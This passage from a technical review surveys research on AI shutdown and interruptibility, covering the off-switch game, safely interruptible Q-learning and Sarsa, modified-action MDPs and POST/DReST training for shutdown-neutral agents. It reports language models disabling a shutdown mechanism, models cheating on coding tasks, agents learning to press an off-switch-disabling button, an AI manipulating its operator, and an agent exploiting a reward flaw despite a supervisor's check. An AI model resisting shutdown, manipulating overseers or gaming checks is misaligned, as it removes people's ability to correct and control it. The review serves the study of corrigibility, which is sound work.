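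If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision then gives the robot information about the sign of U.

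Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the action is harmful in about 16% of cases. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a perfect human is worth Φ(1) + φ(1) ≈ 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The extra 0.083 is the average harm the human prevents.

All of this depends on the human's decision responding to U. If the switch were pressed at random, deferring would yield only a fraction of E[U], which is never better than the best the robot can do alone.

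### How many mistakes the incentive survives

If the human chooses wrongly with probability ε, whatever the stakes, deferring is worth 1.083 × (1 − ε) − 0.083 × ε. This falls to 1, the value of bypassing the switch, when ε is about 7.1%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled mistakes differently. Their human is Boltzmann-rational and chooses between U and 0 at a temperature of β. At β = 0.5, this human misjudges an action worth 0.1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 2 less than 2% of the time. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that

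Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a human whose approval tracks U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

They also plotted Δ against σ and β for several means. When the mean is positive, the robot defers if it is uncertain and the human is reliable, and acts at once if it is certain and the human is unreliable. Their example of the second case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the passenger's judgment is poor, so nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off. When the mean is negative, the robot in the second case switches itself off instead of acting.

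A decade later, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved the exact boundary in these plots: the robot defers if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The table shows both error models applied to an action with a mean value of 1.

| Robot's standard deviation | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Break-even rate of uniform errors | Break-even β | Error rate at that β |
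|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.083 | 7.1% | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.396 | 22.1% | 2 | 30.9% |

A human's error rate alone does not determine whether a robot should defer. With a standard deviation of 1, the incentive to defer persists at more than twice the error rate when the human is Boltzmann-rational as when errors are uniform, because a Boltzmann-rational human errs mostly when little is at stake. The 15.9% error rate is also exactly the chance that the action is harmful, so a human who approved everything would err just as often, and deferring to that human would also be worth exactly 1.

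Halving the robot's standard deviation divides the tolerable β by four, so overconfidence quickly removes the robot's incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated the effect of too much uncertainty, using a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian amount. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers that value, which falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. These results are proofs and numerical calculations and involve no trained agents.

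### Other beliefs and other patterns of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the normal belief and the Boltzmann-rational human, again by proof. In their version five numbers decide what the robot does: the probability p that U is positive, the means e₊ and e₋ of U when it is positive and negative, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human chooses correctly in each case. The value of deferring is

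p × r₊ × e₊ + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × e₋

(The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct version.)

The formula separates wrongly stopping a good action from wrongly allowing a harmful one, which a single error rate would combine. In the normal example, p × e₊ is 1.083 and (1 − p) × e₋ is −0.083. If the human catches every harmful action but wrongly stops more than 7.7% of the good ones, the robot does better by bypassing its switch than by deferring. Deferring cannot be worse than acting if the human never stops a good action, even if they allow every harmful one.

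Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of irrationality. Multiplying r₊ by e₊ is valid only if, given the sign of U, the human's errors are unrelated to the size of U. A Boltzmann-rational human violates this condition. At β = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.91 for the value of deferring, but the true value is 1.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, raise a different objection, that the model unrealistically treats a mistaken human as someone trying to minimize utility. This objection matters less because, with only two options, every mistake means picking the worse one, whatever the motive.

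### Learning from orders

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants, and the human replies once. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead simulated a robot that learns what a human wants from a long series of orders. Each round offers ten actions, each described by ten numerical features. The human's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with both weights and features drawn from normal distributions. The human, who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, orders one action. The robot updates its estimate of the weights and then takes the action it considers best, even if the human ordered a different one.

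Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience (how often it follows orders) and its autonomy advantage (how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys). They proved that the best possible robot acts on the average of all weights consistent with the orders so far, that it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the simulations, the advantage rose as the robot learned, and obedience fell until the robot followed only the optimal orders. When the human was more erratic, the robot's final advantage was larger but took longer to reach.

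Averaging over all possible weights takes a lot of computation, so they compared it with two shortcuts: the single most probable set of weights, and the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that best explain the orders. They proved that the maximum-likelihood robot has two useful properties. If any of these robots would follow the human's first order, it will too. It also behaves the same if it is wrong about β, since a different β only rescales its estimates. The theoretically best robot can go wrong in that case, because it relies too much or too little on the orders relative to its prior.

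In some simulations, the maximum-likelihood robot had the wrong list of features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but its advantage stayed positive and eventually reached the maximum.

Much of the difference comes from how many of the ten actions could be optimal under the robot's model. An order fits the model only if some set of feature weights would make the ordered action the best one. If the model includes a single feature, only two actions qualify, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. The robot treats any other order as a mistake and overrides it. With nine or more features, practically all ten actions qualify.

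Milli and colleagues used this to build a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks separately whether its model could explain each one. If too many orders fail the check, the robot obeys permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the safeguard when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the geometry also limits the check, because a robot whose model includes nine of the ten features can explain every order and therefore passes.

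In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) returned to the off switch with a robot that learns. In each of 1,000 runs, the program drew a random utility function and generated 30 noisy comparisons between pairs of options. The robot used these comparisons to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. Three versions of the robot measured their uncertainty approximately and made similar decisions. A fourth, which kept only its best estimate, never deferred.

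The fourth result illustrates the same paper's theorem that a robot without uncertainty never gains by deferring to an imperfect human. The comparison among the other three actually relaxes an assumption, and it shows that rough approximations of uncertainty were good enough. Benavoli and colleagues equate the fourth robot with a neural network and warn against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty. However, their warning applies to point estimates rather than to neural networks in general, because a network can also estimate its own uncertainty.

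### Errors in the robot's model

So far the robot has been mistaken about how the human chooses or which features matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goal while helping to achieve it. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

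The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both of its figures are above 1. It learns from a shutdown order which figure applies, but still has no reason to stop. The −50 occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected payoff is negative under any strategy. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected payoff of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works.

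Carey works out counterexamples by hand, and one is enough to show that the theorem needs a correct model. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but he concedes that the problem gets worse with learning. A robot that has learned all it can has no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer, which is harmless only if it learned the right thing.

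The post relaxes three more assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, the robot proposes an action worth −1 and the human tells it to shut down. The robot prefers to sit idle and propose something else next round, since another action might be worth 1. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this. The human is also more likely to make mistakes when judging a long plan, but asking about small steps instead takes up the human's time. Even a small penalty for asking can stop the robot from doing so. In the normal example above, it would not consult a perfect human if the penalty exceeded 0.083. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for alternatives and seldom carry out the rejected plan, so the failures may be mild.

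*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a more severe case. An AI can manipulate its operator in a way that changes the operator's request, and it has two theories about how the request will change. If it relies on the more likely theory, its best option is to manipulate the operator and then decode the altered request. If that theory is wrong, the expected payoff is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. Leaving the operator alone and following the request yields 2/3 under either theory.

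### When the robot and the human see different things

The original game assumes that the human has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved that without this assumption an AI may bypass a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same thing. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

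| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

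Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks and the pair earns 1. When the human sees the full number, the pair can earn 4/3, but only if the AI runs one type of code without asking. If the AI can send messages that report everything it sees, it can always defer without loss. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does.

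In each of these cases, bypassing the human raises the payoff that both sides want. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still do harm, because a payoff function seldom captures everything a person cares about. They ran no simulations and leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. One could estimate the frequency, at least for a chosen sampling distribution, by drawing payoff tables and observations at random.

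Two later papers extend the proofs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restores deference in a partially observable game by replacing the single payoff with several strictly ranked objectives, so that deference no longer depends on uncertainty about preferences. Agrawal and colleagues consider several robots. Robots that would each defer alone also defer together if the value of two robots' joint action is the sum of the separate values, but they can fail to defer as a group if the values are combined in other ways.

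### Tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models measure whether a model accepts shutdown, but not whether it does so because it is uncertain about what humans want. In one experiment, summarized by Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them partway through that the next step would trigger a shutdown. Several models from 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority.

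This behavioral evidence neither confirms nor refutes the off-switch theorem. A model might resist because it is certain about its task, because it doubts the user's judgment, or because serving the user was never its goal. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how ambiguous the task is and how reliable the user appears, and see whether resistance changes as the theory predicts.

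*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests rewriting an AI's goal to allow updates, a remedy that does not rely on uncertainty. Its experiments include gridworlds and a coding task in which language models cheated about 90% of the time and nearly always got caught. When the prompt gave the models the rewritten goal, they stopped trying to avoid being shut down for cheating.

The closest test of the game's logic is about when a model should ask the user a question, rather than about shutdown. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests from users whose preferences were partly unknown. A model should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask if each preference allows some action but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change. The models could recognize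 when they needed to ask or propose a change, but they often asked or proposed one when an acceptable action was already available. In the off-switch game, a robot in that position gains nothing by deferring, and it should act if the human's time has any value.

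## Learning algorithms that are interrupted during training

The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants. Another approach is to use a learning algorithm that does not account for the reward lost to interruptions, so that the agent has no reason to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property in the limit of infinite training. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not have it, but a slightly modified version does.

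The paper's example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot outside, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns 0. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, leaving aside how long each job takes. A robot that learns from this average stays indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. It would also have a reason to disable its shutdown button if it could.

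### The term that differs

Both algorithms keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. The agent takes an action, receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and updates the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × N)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The algorithms differ only in N, the estimated value of being in s′.

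| Algorithm | What it uses for N |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest entry for s′ |
| Sarsa | the entry for the action the agent actually takes in s′ |
| Safe Sarsa (the modified version) | the entry for an action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, whether or not the agent takes it |

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which an action the human prefers replaces the agent's own. Sarsa updates its value estimates using the value of the next action taken, even if that action was imposed, so it learns how much reward to expect with interruptions included. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa don't use the imposed action when they estimate the value of the next state, so they learn how much reward the agent could get if it were never interrupted again.

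The proof that Sarsa fails uses an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the starting state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the other state. In that state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If at least half the interruptions take effect, choosing a is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore settles on b and avoids the state where interruptions happen, while Q-learning keeps choosing a.

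### Trying everything infinitely often

The theorems assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions make the last condition hard to meet. If an interruption always forces the same action in some state, the agent never tries the other actions there and cannot learn their values.

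Orseau and Armstrong solve this by having the agent ignore some button presses. The probability that it obeys must stay below 1 during training but approach 1 in the limit. In one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and obeys the button with probability 1 − 1/√n, so on the 100th visit it obeys with probability 0.9.

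This barely satisfies the theorem. Suppose there are four actions and someone presses the button on every visit. The agent then tries an action that neither it nor the human favors with probability 1/(4n) on the nth visit. It will try that action infinitely many times in the limit, but only about 3.6 times on average in the first million visits. The button also fails most often early in training, when the agent is most likely to need stopping. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises a similar objection to the need for a slow schedule, and proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation instead, where it continues to collect reward as if it had not been interrupted.

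A permanent shutdown violates the other condition. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that this line of work involves forcing particular actions on an agent and includes no shutdown state. The theorems are about agents that resume their task later.

### Deep-learning agents in a gridworld

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the prediction on neural networks. In its off-switch environment, an agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Half the time, an interruption at one cell on the route holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps, leaving it with a total of −100. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. An agent that maximizes reward presses the button, while a safely interruptible one ignores it.

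The experiment compared two algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C is on-policy, so it learns from the behavior of its current policy. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, is off-policy and can learn about the best policy while following another. Each algorithm trained a small network for a million steps with 20 random seeds. The experimenters discarded the worst 25% of runs, which makes the results look more consistent than they were. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theorem predicts for Q-learning.

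Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. An interruption forced the action "up", which kept the agent where it was, even if the network had chosen "left". Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that cell often fails, and so treated an effect of the interruption as a property of the warehouse.

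A second environment tests the opposite case, where an agent should take changes to its behavior into account. An agent on its way to gold worth 50 can drink whisky worth 5, after which 90% of its moves are random exploration. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around it when the experimenters replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's.

Leike and colleagues attributed both results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm learns the best policy assuming the agent can follow it, which a drunk agent cannot do. An on-policy algorithm learns from what the agent does, including its failures.

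### MDPs with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is at best incomplete. They extended the MDP with a function that takes the agent's policy and current state and returns the probability that the agent will carry out each action. In an ordinary MDP, these probabilities are the policy's own. The function can represent a supervisor's override, a ban on certain actions, a worn-out motor or the effects of whisky on the agent. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

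The virtual policy is the one the agent has learned, and the empirical policy is the one it carries out after modification. Sarsa's N is ambiguous between the two, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions of the algorithm. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the virtual policy, as Safe Sarsa does, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent carries out.

The paper compares four learning objectives that lead to the same optimal policies in an ordinary MDP, but not when something modifies the agent's actions. An algorithm can respond by steering toward states where the modification constrains it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also choose actions that don't trigger the modification.

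| Objective | Algorithm | Incentive to steer toward freer states | Incentive to avoid triggering modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize total reward directly | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Value of the best available action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the virtual policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the empirical policy | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

(An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and favors those that earn more, without estimating the value of individual actions.)

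Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the policy that would be optimal without any modification, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in the sense that it evaluates the agent's current policy, yet it does not respond to interruptions, so on-policy learning is not what makes an agent respond to them. Safe Sarsa was an earlier example, from 2016, and Leike and colleagues themselves mention that a simple change can make some on-policy algorithms safely interruptible.

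An algorithm's incentive to avoid triggering a modification depends more on which action enters its update than on whether it is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy both learn from the actions the agent actually takes, but only the evolution strategy has this incentive. One could partly defend the original explanation by classifying Virtual Sarsa as off-policy, which is reasonable because the policy it evaluates is not the one that generates its data, but this would not explain the difference between Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy.

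The guarantee for Empirical Sarsa is weaker because there may be no policy for it to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and three actions. The first earns 2 and ends the episode, the second earns −2 and ends it, and the third earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. If the agent is certain to choose the third action, a modification forces the second instead. As long as the agent is not certain to choose the third action, that action is worth more than 2 and is the best choice. Once the agent is certain, the third action is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the first is better, so no policy is consistent with its own value estimates.

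### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt then ran all four algorithms in slightly altered versions of the two gridworlds. The main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, although the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million. They classified each final policy by the direction it favored at the first real choice.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
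|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaves well in both the off-switch and whisky environments. In both, the agent carries out actions it did not choose. An algorithm that ignores this when a supervisor causes it also ignores it when whisky does, so the algorithms that leave the off switch alone fail to protect themselves from damage.

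The experimenters found a partial solution in deciding separately for each environment what the agent records. If a drunk agent records the move it chose instead of the random one it made, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Rainbow's result depended on the same detail, used in reverse. This solution requires someone to know in advance which changes are legitimate oversight and which are damage. It also fails if the modification depends on more of the policy than the agent's choice in its current state.

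The runs mostly illustrate the theorems, since they use tables and small environments, but they depart from some of the theorems' conditions. All three table-based algorithms explored at a fixed rate of 10%, whereas the theorems for the two versions of Sarsa require exploration to fall to zero. In the off-switch environment, the shrinking learning rates that the proofs require were too slow for the algorithms to learn the reward lost to a permanent interruption, so the experimenters used a fixed rate of 0.1. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa then switched back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone, which makes its "No" in the table the least secure of the eight results.

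### A supervisor who checks first

A third environment has a supervisor who tests the agent's policy. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other version by accident. Both versions have a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task, which carries a penalty of 3.

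In all 100 runs of 10 million steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it. The supervisor caught them every time, for an average of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa learned that entering the real task ends badly and chose the simulation, for an average of 0.6. It still tried to exploit the real task when a slip took it there, because it accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. An agent that simply completed both versions of the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy, which maximizes reward directly, learned to take the supervisor's check into account.

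Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward are the most desirable here, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This argument is convincing for an agent in testing, but it depends on the supervisor catching the agent every time. It also means that algorithms indifferent to oversight earn less reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which re-analyzes the model in terms of cause and effect, confirms that an agent generally does worse by ignoring what it knows about overrides. Developers who pick the highest-scoring algorithm would therefore tend to reject the indifferent ones.

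Indifference also discards information, since people usually interrupt an agent because it is doing something wrong. Some roboticists therefore train agents to avoid interventions, but this can produce equally odd behavior. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. When training also kept the agent close to an earlier, partly competent policy, the agent learned to land.

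### From tables to networks

The convergence proofs rely on storing the estimates in a table. Each update changes only one entry, so with enough visits every entry converges to its correct value. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and Q-learning has no general guarantee of convergence. An agent in a large environment also visits most states once or never. The theorems therefore show which behavior an algorithm's update favors, but not that a trained network will behave that way.

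Small changes to a deep-learning algorithm can also undo the property. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several consecutive steps before it uses an estimated value. Those steps include actions that the agent did not choose, so the consequences of those actions affect the update. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three steps, so they used a single step instead. The standard version would presumably also learn something about its off switch.

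Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values, matter more today because developers commonly use them to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. A2C, which is a policy-gradient method, pressed the button. Langlois and Everitt tested a simpler one, REINFORCE, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. A modification made the agent more likely to carry out the actions its policy favored least. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning, which ignored the modification, and 0 for choosing at random. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

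Networks with memory raise a problem that the tabular theorems do not cover. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) applied the modified-action model to simulated drones that have to remember where other aircraft are. They flew each mission twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with an override lasting a second or two and once without. In 15% of the pairs, a drone with an ordinary memory network collided after regaining control in the interrupted flight but did not collide in the uninterrupted one.

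Part of the damage came from the drone's memory. Copying the memory of an interrupted drone into an uninterrupted one, without changing its position, raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after the override made performance worse, because the drone also lost information it needed. Giving the network information about when an override had occurred, and which action it would have taken itself, cut the 15% to between 4% and 6%.

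These drone experiments do not show whether a modern network would resist interruption. The overrides came at random times during training, so the drone could do nothing to prevent them. The training method left interrupted steps out of the policy update but kept them in the value estimates. By Langlois and Everitt's analysis, an agent trained this way might well learn to avoid overrides if it could influence when they happen.

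There seem to be no independent replications of the original experiments. Langlois's *MAMDP Experiments* provides code and commands that reproduce the 2021 results. The 2021 gridworld runs partially replicate the 2017 ones, using tables instead of networks, and the results agree for Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa. A direct test on current systems would give a policy-gradient agent a way to disable its overrides, vary whether the update uses the action the agent chose or the one imposed on it, and count how often the agent disables the overrides.

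*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. Instead of relying on indifference, it advises developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, which in the off-switch gridworld would mean removing the button from the floor.

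## Training agents to be neutral about when they are shut down

Safely interruptible algorithms prevent the reward lost to interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes changing the agent's preferences instead. The agent would try to do as well as possible for any given running time but would have no preference between running times. Thornley proves that, under a few further assumptions, such an agent never resists shutdown when resisting would mean giving something up.

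### From preferences to behavior

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from an agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps. Preference is defined here only by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y and lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them. Thornley's central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but chooses at random between any two of different lengths.

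Having no preference between two lengths differs from valuing them equally. If a paperclip-making agent valued a short and a long trajectory equally, one extra paperclip in the long one would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Under POST, no improvement is large enough to create a preference between lengths. Thornley compares this to a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, even if the mint has chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

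Real agents rarely know how long they will run, so they choose between lotteries over trajectories. With three extra conditions, POST implies that an agent has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same set of possible trajectory lengths. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't pay to make one more likely. For example, someone happy to let a wheel pick the flavor wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. So the agent never pays to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality, but "non-payment" is clearer because the experiments use Neutrality for a different measurement.

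Non-payment leads to allowing shutdown under two more assumptions. The first is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that does at least as well at every length and better at one or more. The second is that the agent never takes an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the options that remain.

In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it.

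| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths, so the agent always allows it. It doesn't choose at random here, because both choices give each length some chance and so count as lotteries over the same lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent will always see its options this way, since it should never be completely certain how long it will run.

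If resisting is free, the argument no longer applies, and an agent without a preference might resist some of the time.

### A reward that discourages repetition

Ordinary training tends to eliminate random choice, because a fully observable MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The remedy in Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, is a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. It cannot tell one run from another, so it cannot simply alternate. In run i, a coin of value c earns

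λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length.

In one example gridworld, shutdown comes after two moves. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in that time, or press a button that delays shutdown by one move and lets it reach a coin worth 4. Since m is 2 for the short length and 4 for the long one, the best coin at either length earns a reward of 1 before the discount. In this example, λ is 0.9 and the agent presses the button in the first run. In the second run, the best coin earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if the agent presses the button again, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it doesn't.

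The Usefulness score is the expected fraction of coin value the agent collects, out of the total available at the length it chose. The Neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), which for two lengths runs from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. The table covers 32 runs by agents that always take the best coin for their chosen length, so all three have a Usefulness of 1.

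| How often the agent presses the button | Total DReST reward | Neutrality | Average coin value per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15.9 | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 22.9 | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 32.7 | 1 | 3 |

Strict alternation would earn 32.9, slightly more than random choice, if the agent could keep count. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward also maximizes Usefulness and Neutrality. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't establish what an agent learns in a finite amount of training.

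### Tables and networks in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first used REINFORCE to train agents that stored their policies in a table. In their main gridworld, ten agents trained with DReST reached an average Neutrality of 0.99 and Usefulness of 0.90 after about 131,000 runs. Ten default agents, which earned each coin's plain value, scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness.

They also relaxed an assumption of their theorem. Dividing by m requires the designer to know the best possible result at each length, which is unrealistic for a complicated task, so they dropped the division. They then varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. With two lengths, a score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the less common length 11% of the time.

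These agents faced the same gridworld in training and testing. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds, tuned them on 96 others and tested them on 200 more. The networks had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and learned through two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

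| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in training | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

Training on a wider variety of gridworlds made agents much more neutral in new ones. The 976 gridworlds were 34 original designs plus rotated, reflected and shifted copies. In shorter runs of 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on the 34 originals alone scored 0.524 for Neutrality in new gridworlds, compared with 0.805 for agents trained on all 976.

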